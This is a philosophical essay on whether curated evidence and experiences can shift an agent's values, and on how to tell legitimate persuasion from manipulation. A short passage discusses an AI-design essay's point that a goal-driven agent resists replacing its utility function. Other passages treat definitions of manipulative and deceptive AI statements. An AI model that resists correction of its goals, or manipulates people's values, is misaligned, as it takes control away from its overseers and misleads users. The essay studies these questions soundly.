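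Even the figure of 6 may be too high. If the curator picked the worst of the bad lives, she knows what those are like but has to guess about the rest. She also hasn't experienced any human lives. If ten equally vivid ones would have raised the value of the other grant by half too, from 3 to 4.5, the grant for people would again have the higher value, even with her mistake about selection. The order might matter as well, since a tolerable life might feel worse or better after nine terrible ones.

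Telling the grant-maker that the lives are atypical may not be enough. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) showed people a videotaped interview with a supposed prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. The interview shifted their opinions of prison guards in general, even when the experimenters had told them he was atypical. The grant-maker may find it harder to discount the lives than the viewers did a single interview, because there are ten of them and she remembers them as her own.

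She could insist that the curator draw the ten at random, so that her view of how common bad lives are would no longer depend on his choice. But if her estimate is right, about three of the ten would be bad. She would still have spent time in three crates, and any aversion this conditioned would stay with her when she turned to the human applications.

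## Whether an idealised reasoner is immune

A curator shifted the grant-maker's values because the grant-maker had seen only some of the sows, had not thought through every implication of her views, and could not separate what she learned in the headset from how it made her feel. These look like ordinary human limits. Philosophers often ask what an *idealised reasoner* would value, meaning an imagined agent with specified improvements, such as full information, perfect consistency or unlimited time to reflect. If such a reasoner were immune to curators, the grant-maker could aim for its values, and they would stay the same however badly she was misled along the way.

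### The argument for immunity

The case for immunity runs as follows:

1. A fully informed reasoner knows every fact, so a curator has no facts left to select.
2. A logically omniscient reasoner has already drawn every conclusion, so a curator has no argument left to present.
3. A perfectly rational reasoner responds only to facts and arguments, so vividness, repetition and flattery have no effect on it.
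4. Therefore a curator can make no difference to the values such a reasoner ends up with.

The premise about information is nearly true by definition. Someone who has watched all forty clips can't be misled by a film cut from five of them. But Sobel and Rosati doubt that one mind could be fully informed about different lives, and Velleman's objection about words and pictures still applies.

Trolling works only on a reasoner that has not yet recognised some theorem, so the premise about logic also holds for any logically omniscient reasoner. Nobody could build such a reasoner, because no computer program could be logically omniscient, but that doesn't make the premise false.

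The premise about rationality is harder to defend. If being "rational" means only being consistent and choosing effective means, it doesn't determine which of a reasoner's two conflicting ultimate values should give way. If facts and arguments don't settle the conflict, then mood, upbringing or the last thing the reasoner imagined will. We can't simply exclude imagination, because on Bernard Williams's view it is part of deliberating well, and a person can be criticised for lacking a desire they would have after vividly imagining the thing. A simulation can influence a reasoner who deliberates well in this sense.

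Even if all three premises are true, they show only that nobody can change the values of a reasoner who is already ideal. The grant-maker isn't ideal, so some *idealisation procedure* has to make her so. She would have to learn the facts and live through the experiences in some order, which a curator could choose. The argument therefore needs a further premise, the *single-outcome premise*, that a given agent would end up with the same values whatever route the procedure took.

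The single-outcome premise can fail even when the idealisation leaves nothing out. Suppose the grant-maker gives animal suffering a weight of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and funds animal welfare if the weight is at least 0.5. Her idealisation includes a year at an animal sanctuary, which moves the weight halfway to 1, and a year in a children's hospital, which moves it halfway to 0.

| Order | Weight at first | After one year | After both | Grant goes to |
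|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary, then hospital | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.325 | People |
| Hospital, then sanctuary | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.575 | Animals |

She has the same experiences in both rows. Repeating them doesn't help, because her weight then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 indefinitely, and whoever chooses the last year decides the grant. If she were conditionalising on evidence, the order would make no difference. To correct for the recency of the last year, even a rational person would need to know what weight she would have without the distortion, and on many views of value no such weight exists until the procedure produces one.

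### Values as the output of a procedure

*Idealising subjectivism* is the best-known view of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it as the view that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to an agent, if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. The word "because" is needed since a person who believes in objective moral facts could also agree that an ideal reasoner would value what is good, as such a reasoner would notice the facts. The subjectivist says instead that the ideal reasoner's attitudes make something good for that agent.

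The view appeals to people who doubt that value is a feature of the world like mass, but who still think they can be wrong about what to value. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know it is a simple robot that feels nothing. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and keeps paying to swap her tickets. Harriet takes pleasure in a colleague's failures and wishes she didn't. Each could say they would want something else if better informed, more consistent or more like the person they hope to be.

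Only Alfred has made a straightforward mistake about how to get what he wants. Francene has to drop one of her preferences, and she can't work out which one from facts about the three cities. Harriet has to put one desire above another. Idealisation therefore has to correct errors and also make a conflicted person's values coherent, and Carlsmith doubts that there is one right way to make them coherent.

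Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its design. We could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and intelligent, then check that the slot's contents were the same, so we could easily tell an improvement from a change of values. But we wouldn't need to idealise Clippy to learn what it values, because we could read the slot. People's beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, with no separate slot for values, and on idealising subjectivism their true values are whatever the procedure produces. Requiring the procedure to leave a person's values alone therefore doesn't help. Nor can we check the output against an independent truth, as we can use a clock to check whether someone is a good judge of the time.

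The output may also be very strange. A human brain can't hold every relevant fact, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors, which compute something that no human concept covers. He says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. He warns the ordinary Joe that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Joe can't see, or he may have gone wrong a million steps ago. The fact that he developed from Joe's own psychology doesn't settle which, because a brainwashed Joe would have developed from it too.

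The same doubt arises about much smaller steps. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing before reading it, but will think afterwards that it helped them see the truth. If full information includes having read every book, the idealised altruist has read this one and may have become an egoist.

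### Three ways to choose the procedure

Full information is the natural candidate for a procedure chosen without consulting the agent's attitudes, since no new discovery could prove a fully informed agent wrong. But it is hard to see why the result should have authority. We could in principle build a galaxy-sized mind starting from a dog, and few people would consult that mind about whether to have the dog put down. Full information also doesn't resolve the conflicts. If Hume was right that what we know now can't tell us what to want for its own sake, knowing everything won't tell us either.

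Most philosophers therefore add further conditions, such as calm, empathy or a taste for simple principles. Each condition needs a defence, and the obvious defence is that it makes people more accurate. Subjectivists cannot use this defence, because they hold that there is nothing for values to be accurate about. For them, the success of simple theories in physics gives no reason to prefer simple values. Choosing calm over passion as the ideal state for judging is already a value judgement.

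The second option is to use whichever procedure the agent endorses. This fits subjectivism better, but people are as conflicted about procedures as about everything else. Telling them to resolve this by the best procedure is like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it. This option also gives their opinions about procedures an odd priority over their other values. Suppose the grant-maker trusts a method of reflection until she learns that it would make her stop caring about her friends. She might reasonably drop the method, but this option automatically favours the method over her objection. And some people would endorse a procedure that locks in their present convictions before they learn anything new. The second option also makes a curator's work easy, because persuading the agent that, say, a year of silence with a certain teacher is how people find out what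 they really value removes the need to control the whole process of idealisation.

The remaining option is to use the procedure the agent would endorse if idealised. This is circular until we say how to idealise the agent, and requiring the procedure to endorse itself rules out few procedures. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would think the brainwashing had corrected their values. Adding checks leads to a regress. Suppose a value counts if ten copies of a person would still hold it after a thousand years of discussion, with another ten copies checking every step. There seems to be no reason to stop at ten copies or a thousand years, and if more copies or more time would give a different answer, the first answer was wrong.

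A defender of idealisation can accept some vagueness. Perhaps nearly all of the grant-maker's possible ideal selves care about suffering, and none wants to spend her life eating bricks. She could then be confident that eating bricks would be a mistake, even though her ideal selves disagree about other things. This seems right, and it makes her partly immune, because a curator who wanted her to eat bricks would have to damage her in ways that no sensible procedure allows. But many of her ideal selves would favour helping sows and many others would favour helping people, so a curator who wants to change which grant she makes needs only to steer her from one group to the other.

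Carlsmith concludes that an idealised self is at most an adviser. Even if every idealisation procedure led to the same person, you could refuse to follow that person if they were a villain. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing whom to listen to. That may be a good way to live, but it does not make them immune, since a curator can influence which advisers they hear from and what they choose.

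### Would all ideal reasoners agree?

The selection of observations, arguments and experiences would matter much less if idealised reasoners reached the same values regardless. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that we can hope for such convergence. He held that people have a reason to bring something about only if every possible fully rational being would want it in their circumstances. He included every possible being because agreement among people who merely happened to start with similar desires would be an accident. His hope rested partly on past moral disputes that had seemed impossible to settle but ended after argument. Smith thought the best explanation was that people were converging on truths that reasoning can reach.

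If Smith was right, the single-outcome premise follows, since a curator who changes what the grant-maker encounters can only delay her reaching the same values. Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that differences of taste are not a problem for this view, because a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that each should order what they like. Ideals are different, because a person who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even in a situation where they would enjoy it. Idealised reasoners would therefore have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all their ideals, including personal ones. Someone who wants to dress well even if they stop caring about clothes would have to give up that ideal or find that every rational being shares it.

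Sobel also doubts the evidence from history. Much past agreement depended on factual errors, religious authority or a shared moral vocabulary, or arose because the losing side was in no position to object. To support Smith, we would need a series of cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of good arguments. This is especially important here because agreement that priests, teachers and censors helped to produce is evidence that curators can shape people's values, rather than evidence of immunity to them.

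Smith's standard is also unusually easy to fail. *The Moral Problem* discusses the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of the "successful criminal". *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's reply to it is inadequate, because moral facts on his account require all fully rational agents to agree. A single rational dissenter would mean that there were no moral facts. Sobel notes that if ideal reasoners fail to converge, Smith's account also seems to imply that nobody has a reason to do anything, even to avoid pain, which is hard to believe.

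Thirty years later, Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) called the original attempt to establish convergence a failure. The paper imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together, taking full account of the other's objections. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon ends up believing in duties that people could justify to one another. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of these two must have started from a bad premise. But we can't say which without already knowing what ideal reasoners would conclude, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

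Smith now defends a narrower convergence. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A good parasite, for example, feeds well at its host's expense. Smith thinks agents are such a kind, and that the best agents are those who most reliably do what they have reason to do. An agent whose desires are merely coherent isn't very reliable, because its earlier self may wreck its later self's plans and other agents may get in its way. Smith therefore includes two desires in the definition of an ideal agent that lives among others like itself. It wants all agents to be able to learn about the world and get what they want in it, and it wants not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. All ideal agents share these two desires, whatever else they want.

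The argument produces agreement by building it into the definition of "ideal". A person could accept that such agents are more reliable and still not see why they should want what a reliable agent wants. David Enoch raised a similar objection to earlier attempts to derive morality from agency, asking why anybody should mind being a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the extra aims. Even if Smith is right, the argument wouldn't settle the grant-maker's question. Smith defines agents broadly enough to include magpies and sharks, so pigs presumably qualify too, but the argument doesn't establish how much it matters to help a pig compared with a person, which is the number a curator is trying to change.

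In *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally* (August 2025), the independent researcher Michele Campolo gives a different argument for agreement, based on suffering. The argument concerns agents that can feel good and bad. Such agents learn to reason because accurate beliefs are useful, then notice that pain and pleasure matter more to them than anything else, and reason about why. Suppose you can press a button to prevent terrible suffering that you would otherwise undergo next week. You would press it, although you feel nothing yet. Now suppose the suffering will be a stranger's, and that you will feel neither guilt nor sympathy whatever you do. Campolo expects most readers to press the button again, and takes this to show that knowing what suffering is like can motivate a reasoner no matter whose suffering it is.

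Campolo argues that if an agent concludes that nothing matters but allows even a small chance that it is wrong, that chance should decide what it does, because it has nothing to lose if nothing matters. This again weights moral views by credence, with the view that nothing matters giving every option a value of zero. A follow-up from April 2026 describes how an agent moved by reflexes and habits might come to prefer being moved by reasoning.

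The button example shows that people can act for others without feeling anything. But someone who presses it for a stranger may already have cared about strangers, and removing the guilt and sympathy of the moment doesn't remove that concern. The argument from small chances works against a nihilist, who has no competing aims, but it is much weaker against an egoist, who thinks that he himself matters a great deal. Campolo makes the core claim more modestly, saying that nobody who knew everything about pleasure and pain could think a world of flourishing people worse than one in which everyone is always depressed. Even if all ideal reasoners agree about that, they could disagree about almost every choice a donor faces.

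### Coherent monsters

Sharon Street, a philosopher who holds that reasons depend on what an agent already values, denies that even this much agreement is guaranteed. Street describes an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun above everything else. He has no false beliefs or conflicting desires, and he has thought it all through. According to Street, he makes no mistake by his own standards, and there are no other standards by which he could be mistaken. Street accepts this conclusion, which critics regard as a reason to reject the theory.

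Campolo would ask why Caligula keeps his taste for torture once he understands how he acquired it and knows he could have had other tastes. Caligula can answer that if he changed, there would be less torture. He can know exactly what his victims feel, and that knowledge may be part of his enjoyment.

Street also defends a milder example from Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) notes that the case changes if his preferences change at midnight, as Tuesday begins. He would book an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid mild discomfort on Monday, then wake up on Tuesday appalled. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would be in conflict. This man fails by the standard of Smith's new theory, because his Monday self interferes with his Tuesday self. That objection doesn't apply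 if he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, gives a reason to doubt that moral facts, if they exist, would settle what a fully informed reasoner should do. Two communities could each have their own word that they use to guide action. In some emergency, killing one person to save five might satisfy the first community's word, while letting the five die satisfies the second's. The communities could know and agree on every fact about the properties these words describe and still act differently. Someone who belongs to neither community would still have to decide which word to follow.

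These examples count strongly against universal agreement, but they don't refute immunity. Immunity requires that one agent would end up with the same values whatever a curator did, but different agents can end up with different values. Caligula may be the most immune agent imaginable, since no film or argument will ever make him kinder. Agreement among all ideal reasoners would be enough for immunity but isn't necessary for it, so the dispute is about whether the single-outcome premise holds for each person separately.

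For Caligula and Clippy that premise is plausible, because their values were coherent and settled before anyone idealised them. For ordinary people, the limited evidence is against it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of trolley cases affected philosophers' judgements even when they had to reflect for fifteen seconds. That is far short of idealised reflection, and a thousand years might remove the effect. It might also create new order effects, because there would be many more things to consider. Unless reflection tracks a moral truth, there is no obvious reason why considering things in different orders would eventually lead to the same values.

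### When free information hurts

An agent who isn't immune could try to protect herself by refusing to look at new evidence. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 seems to show that this is never sensible. An agent who maximises expected utility and conditionalises on what she learns can't expect to do worse by getting information before she decides, provided that getting it doesn't itself lower her utility.

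The proof compares two sums. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a given evidence e. An agent who decides now must choose one act for all cases, so the best she can do is

max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e).

An agent who looks first can choose a different act for each piece of evidence, and expects

Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)].

The second sum can't be smaller, because she could always choose the same act whatever she learned. In the job-training example, funding the charity at once is worth 2.8 to the grant-maker. If she waits for the trial, there is a 0.44 chance of a good result, which would make funding worth about 6.73. There is a 0.56 chance of a poor result, in which case she keeps the money and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.44 × 6.73, or about 2.96. The extra 0.16 comes from avoiding a bad grant when the result is poor.

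The theorem also covers selected evidence if she knows how the curator selected it. But the flawed hormone test still served the curator even though it caused her no loss on average, so an agent can avoid expected loss without being immune.

Good's proof assumes that the agent who chooses later will use the same utility function as the agent who decides whether to look. If her values might change, the later self picks the act that is best by its own values, and the earlier self may hate the result. Suppose the grant-maker is offered Carlsmith's novel. She thinks that what it would teach her about people is worth 5. She also thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it will make her an egoist who stops giving, which by her present values would cost 20. Reading it is worth

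5 − 0.4 × 20 = −3,

so she should leave it on the shelf, although it is free and contains nothing false. She should read it only if the chance of conversion is below 0.25. She might also find a way to read it safely. If she could first sign an irrevocable pledge that reduced the cost of conversion to 10, reading would be worth 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 1.

An egoist offered a novel that turns people into altruists could do the same sum and leave that one on the shelf. The calculation protects whatever values the reader has at the time, good or bad. It also assumes that a change would be pure loss. Suppose the grant-maker thinks that some conversions are insights, and that an insight would be worth as much as a corruption would cost. If q is her credence that a conversion would be an insight, the book is worth

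5 + 0.4 × [20q − 20(1 − q)] = 16q − 3.

She should then read it if q is at least about 0.19. If she treats the book as evidence on the question, Good's theorem applies again, and a conversion would only be learning. But somebody who accepts idealising subjectivism has trouble assigning q any value, because on that view the conversion is an insight only if her ideal self has read the book, and that depends on which idealising procedure she picks.

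### Fixing goals and filtering inputs

A more drastic defence is to make one's values impossible to change. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, an essay on AI design, points out that a utility function is no use for judging whether to replace it, because "it will always say 'No'". An agent that wants paperclips expects fewer of them if it starts wanting something else. "Always" is slightly too strong, though. If the agent could make only a million paperclips by itself, and a stranger reliably offered it a billion to start wanting staples, it should accept by the standard of its current utility function.

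Keeping a goal fixed doesn't keep behaviour fixed either, since selected footage could still lead the grant-maker to move money from people to pigs. To prevent this, she would also have to keep her beliefs about what matters fixed, and then she couldn't learn that she had been wrong about pigs.

The essay expresses the hope that an AI whose goals are nearly right would see that they might be mistaken and help to correct them, rather than keep them fixed. To do this, the AI needs a standard other than its current utility function. The essay proposes using what the people the AI serves would agree with if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. This brings back the problem of choosing an idealisation procedure, this time for the people. The essay allows that there may be no final answer, only a direction of improvement, and that this direction might split at some point. An AI that reached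 such a split would have to stop or choose, and anyone advising it at that point would have a great deal of influence.

Filtering inputs is less drastic. An agent could block anything that would significantly change its values, apart from the kinds of influence it specifically wants. This would stop a hypnotic pattern on a screen, but also a friend who compares a kicked dog with a pig in a crate. The grant-maker could make an exception for helpful friends only if she could already tell help from manipulation. She might instead think things over alone until she is wise enough to judge whom to trust. This would keep out new curators, but she would still be reflecting with the values she got from her parents, teachers and favourite films. The order in which she considers things can also still shape her values, even if she chooses that order herself.

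All these defences can also prevent an agent from correcting bad values. Campolo asks readers to imagine building an AI in the year 1500 that could explain convincingly why witch hunts are a terrible idea, when most people around them think the opposite. A magistrate of that time who had fixed his goals or filtered out upsetting arguments would have gone on sending women to the stake, and would have seen the AI as the kind of influence he needed to block.

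As a compromise, an agent could let its values change only in small steps and approve each step in advance. The grant-maker might accept any argument that moves her weight on animal suffering by no more than 0.05. But a curator who supplies the arguments can still take her from 0.3 to 0.5 in four steps, each of which she approves. She could also cap the total change at 0.1 so that nobody could bring her to the threshold, but the cap would stop a friend who was right as well as a manipulative film-maker.

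## How to tell persuasion from manipulation of values

A cap on total change depends only on how far the grant-maker's values have moved. To treat a helpful friend and a manipulative film-maker differently, she has to look at how each one changes her values.

A person can check whether a change in her factual beliefs was a mistake. If an orator persuades her that two plus two is five, something has gone wrong, however he did it. But a change in her values also changes the standard she would use to check it, so Carlsmith's altruist condemns the novel before reading it and approves of it afterwards. People who believe in objective moral truths think one of these verdicts is correct, but this doesn't help them settle the dispute, because the altruist and the egoist can both claim to have the truth.

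Ammann therefore asks whether the values changed in an acceptable way, not whether the new values are good. If they did, the change is *legitimate*, a word Ammann borrows from political philosophy. Similarly, we can call a government legitimate because it won a fair election, even if we dislike its laws.

### Why the usual definitions fall short

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three families. *Trickery* accounts hold that a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion the situation doesn't warrant. These accounts describe Iago's treatment of Othello well, but they are harder to apply to a film that makes a viewer feel guilty about eating pork. On these accounts, the film is manipulative if the guilt is excessive, but that depends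 on how much pigs' suffering matters, which is what the viewer was trying to decide. Robert Noggle's 2025 theory that manipulators work by inducing mistakes has the same problem.

*Bypassing* accounts hold that a manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning. They fit subliminal advertising, if it works, but they fit nagging and guilt-tripping less well, because people usually notice these. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would also count dressing up for an interview, or asking someone to imagine being in the victim's place, as manipulation. Massimo Renzo (2025) suggests instead that manipulators interfere with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether these reasons are moral, prudential or simply whatever the person takes them to be.

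Accounts that define manipulation as *pressure* cover nagging and emotional blackmail, but the novel puts no pressure on anyone. Shlomo Cohen (2025) concludes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and that influences only resemble its clearest examples to a greater or lesser degree. If so, we should expect any criterion to be unreliable in borderline cases, but it should still get the clear ones right.

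### Six cases

- **The novel.** This is Carlsmith's book that turns altruists into egoists without a single falsehood.
- **The bliss machine.** Also from Carlsmith, who credits Carl Shulman with the idea. People who spend time in it come to think that time in the machine is the highest good. It gives the brain very strong reward signals, but of the same kind as those from travel, fine food or romantic love.
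- **Daniel's jazz.** Ammann's Daniel dozes off at a concert that a friend has taken him to, but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and comes to love jazz.
- **Elsa's jazz.** Elsa comes to love jazz too, after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques on its members.
- **The home town.** A child grows up in a town and becomes deeply attached to it.
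- **The omitted fact.** A woman is discussing abortion with a man and wants to persuade him of her strongly pro-choice view. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against it. She thinks this would be a mistake, so she doesn't mention them.

The last case is *rational manipulation*, which Breakey (2023) defines by five conditions in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim; she sincerely believes it and thinks it justified; she knows of something true that the listener might count against it; she deliberately withholds this fact because she fears it would mislead him; and he has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it.

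Most people would accept what happened to Daniel and the child, and object to what happened to Elsa. Breakey argues that we should object to the omission too. The novel and the machine are hard cases, so a criterion that handles the other four could help us judge them.

### Influences that work whatever their content

Carlsmith, again crediting Shulman, suggests that an influence is more suspect if it would have worked with any content. For example, an orator who could have convinced you of anything is a dubious source of values. Elsa's cult fails this test, since it could presumably have used the same drugs and techniques to make her love polka.

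The test has a solid basis for factual claims. A curator with forty clips could have made the same film whatever pigs feel, so the film was no evidence about what they feel. But if there is no independent truth about values, we can't compare how often an influence works when a value is correct and when it isn't. Carlsmith accepts that this rationale doesn't carry over to values.

The home town also fails, because a child who had grown up elsewhere would have loved somewhere else. The novel passes, because replacing its story with a railway timetable would not produce egoists. The omission passes too, because the content of the woman's arguments persuades the man. Daniel's case depends on whether several weeks of attentive listening would have made him love any music, which he probably doesn't know. The machine is unclear for a similar reason. Its rewards might attach people to anything that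 came with them, or the users might be responding to how good the experience is.

### Who steers the change

Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel had an inkling of something valuable in jazz, which is what Callard calls a proleptic reason. He could also have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first few meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology.

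Ammann adds an intermediate case. A recommendation algorithm shows Finley one jazz video after another, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed with jazz, going to concerts and reading books about it. Finley had no inkling of jazz's appeal beforehand, the company's economic interests shaped the selection, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But closing an app is much easier than leaving a cult. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

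The criterion gives the wrong answer about attachment to a home town. A small child chooses neither the town nor the attachment, and children don't choose most of the other things they learn to care about. Ammann calls the account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education.

Ammann's criterion works better for the omitted fact. The man can ask questions or read more, but he doesn't know that anything is missing, so he has no reason to do either. The novel shows that the criterion can also be too lenient. A reader who has heard what the book does and opens it anyway can stop at any page. By Ammann's criterion she directs her own conversion, although an altruist might still call it brainwashing. The machine's users also enter freely, but each visit may make it harder to stay away.

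### When an earlier self binds a later one

A commenter on Ammann's essay argued that self-determination isn't enough to make a change in values legitimate. Antidepressants can change what people care about, and we accept this partly because people choose to take them. But if a patient has a rare reaction and develops schizophrenia, having chosen the pill doesn't make the resulting change legitimate.

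The reader then imagined a pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1 per cent more like a mass murderer. You might take one for the good the money could do, but each pill makes you more willing to take the next. You could foresee this and sign a contract that stops you from taking any more, but after a few pills you may want to break it. Ammann's criterion supports both your earlier and your later self, because each directs the process only if it gets its way on the contract.

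The grant-maker faced the same problem when she considered signing an irrevocable pledge before opening the novel. The pledge would protect her altruistic plans, but she would still have to pay if the novel turned her into an egoist.

It seems right to enforce the contract about the pills, which the earlier self chose before they took effect, but to release a woman who signed over her future earnings to a sect at eighteen and had stopped believing by thirty. If we always sided with the earlier self, she would still be bound. If we always sided with the later self, nobody could protect themselves against a corruption they see coming. We can treat the two cases differently because twelve years of experience is a better way to find out what matters than swallowing a pill. This judgement depends on the quality of the process, not on who directed it.

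Another commenter thought the criterion too strict, because some worthwhile changes may be dangerous to stop halfway, like crossing a rope bridge. The commenter would allow such changes if the person's present self and idealised self both approved. Ammann saw the appeal of this but replied that a person may have several idealised selves, and that nobody knows what they would approve. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good outcomes. For example, it would generally rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful.

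### Approval before and after

Another possible test is whether the person approves of the change. Requiring approval afterwards is too weak, because the egoist, the machine's users and Elsa would all give it. Requiring approval beforehand excludes these three, but it gives no answer about the home town, since the child had no earlier view. It would also have allowed a magistrate in 1500 to reject any argument against witch hunts. If we require both, Daniel passes, but nobody could legitimately lose a value they were determined to keep.

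A more promising version is to ask people to approve a method before they know which way it will push them. The grant-maker could agree to spend a day with the best defenders of each grant without knowing who would persuade her. She can't approve the novel this way, because she already knows which way it will push her.

She can still find out whether she regards the conversion as learning. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski says that Alice *endorses* Bob's opinion if she expects she would adopt it once she knew what it was. The altruist can treat her future self as Bob. If she thinks the novel would teach her something, hearing that it would make her an egoist should already move her towards egoism. If it doesn't, she doesn't regard the conversion as learning. The test shows what she thinks of the book, but she could be wrong. Demski points out that people shouldn't always trust their future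 opinions, since they may be drunk, exhausted or forgetful when they form them.

The omission works only if the man doesn't know about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test". He would refuse if she asked his permission to leave things out. He may be content with his new opinion, but perhaps only until he discovers what she kept from him.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines an AI system's statement as manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice away from what they would endorse in *semi-ideal conditions*. A person is in these conditions if someone has presented them with all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and they have had enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move the person's beliefs away from what they would believe in those conditions.

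An influence can be manipulative without being deceptive. Suppose the grant-maker starts with her original credence of 0.3 about animal suffering, would reach 0.45 in semi-ideal conditions, and is at 0.52 after watching an AI-generated film. The film isn't deceptive on that question, because it moved her credence from 0.15 away from 0.45 to 0.07 away. But it is manipulative with respect to the grant, because she now funds animal welfare, whereas with a credence of 0.45 she would value that grant at 0.9 and the human grant at 1.

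Tarsney avoids an objective standard of good choices. Such a standard would allow an AI system to hide a vaccine's side effects or exaggerate the psychological benefits of giving to charity, as long as people ended up believing and doing the right things. In practice, developers or regulators would also have to decide what the right things were. Semi-ideal conditions, by contrast, are something researchers could approximate with real people. They could compare what people choose at first, what people choose after hearing from the system, and what people endorse after a proper investigation. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model.

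Tarsney's and Breakey's definitions differ on whether omitting the fact was manipulative. Suppose the man would have agreed with the woman even after hearing about fetal development and thinking it over. Her silence then moved him towards the view he would endorse, so it wouldn't be manipulative by Tarsney's standard. Breakey thinks she still wronged him by deciding what he could be trusted to hear. Her silence also left him with a belief he couldn't defend if the fact came up later, and with whatever flaw in his reasoning she had been worried about.

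Tarsney's approach works best when people would reach a stable verdict in semi-ideal conditions, which they may not do on questions of value. If the novel is in every library, a full presentation of what is available might have to include it. The philosophers who judged trolley cases had all the relevant information, but the order of the cases still affected their answers.

### Surviving the best opposing case

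Perhaps a change in a person's values is legitimate if it would last after they heard the strongest case against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a related idea to define rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. It describes manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. Demski's signs of good reasoning include that it survives attempts to disprove it and that no equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion.

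This test works well for the omitted fact. If the man would abandon his new view after learning about fetal development, the persuasion depended on his ignorance. If he would keep it, the change passes this test, as it passes Tarsney's.

The test is much less reliable when an influence changes how people respond to the opposing case. A thorough enough cult could leave Elsa unable to take criticism of it seriously. The machine's users might listen to a lecture on friendship, remain unmoved and go back to the machine. The new egoist may find even the best novel about altruism sentimental. All three changes would pass the test because they are hard to reverse. Brandt's test had a similar flaw, since it counted a desire as rational if the desire was too firmly established to change.

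The test can also be too strict. In the earlier example, the grant-maker spent a year at an animal sanctuary and a year in a children's hospital, and the second year undid the first year's effect on the grant, whichever order they came in. The test would therefore reject both experiences, although both seem to be good ways to learn what matters.

### Accepted practices of reasoning

Demski distinguishes what people endorse from what they ought to endorse. An AI system that tried to maximize endorsement would probably find flaws in the way people decide what to trust. Demski therefore wants AI systems to aim for *legitimacy*, which here means reasoning that is actually good. The essay lists dozens of signs of legitimacy, including that the logic is valid, that nobody produced the reasoning to reach a chosen conclusion, that several independent arguments agree, and that the people concerned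 have had a chance to object. Demski doesn't expect a simple theory to capture them all, and hopes that people and AI systems can improve their understanding of legitimacy together.

We can test this by asking whether the change came through a practice of reasoning that the person accepts. Daniel's change passes because listening attentively is an accepted way to learn about music. Elsa's fails because she never accepted drugs and coercion as a way to find out what is worth loving. The test doesn't apply to the home town, because growing attached to a place isn't reasoning. Reading fiction is an accepted practice, but a book that nearly always pushes readers the same way is an odd example of it. It is also unclear whether the bliss machine belongs with travel and good food or with heroin.

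The test explains why the same omission can be acceptable in one setting and wrong in another. Breakey points out that jurors know the rules exclude some kinds of evidence, and that everyone expects a salesperson to present only one side. A speaker with only five minutes may give her best arguments and leave out objections. None of this is rational manipulation, because the listener can allow for what is left out. Cases are difficult when expectations conflict. For example, if your best friend sells cars, you may expect frank advice but get a sales pitch.

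However, people accept different practices, some of them bad. A commenter on Demski's essay objected that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to different final values. The magistrate of 1500 belonged to a respected legal practice with its own standards of evidence. After a year in the cult, Elsa may accept its methods. To exclude such practices, we have to judge them, and we could disagree about those judgements just as we disagreed about the values.

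| Case | Depends on its content | Self-directed | Approved before | Approved after | Survives opposing case | Accepted practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Passes | Passes if warned | Fails | Passes | Probably passes | Unclear |
| Bliss machine | Unclear | Less with each visit | Fails | Passes | Probably passes | Unclear |
| Daniel's jazz | Unclear | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
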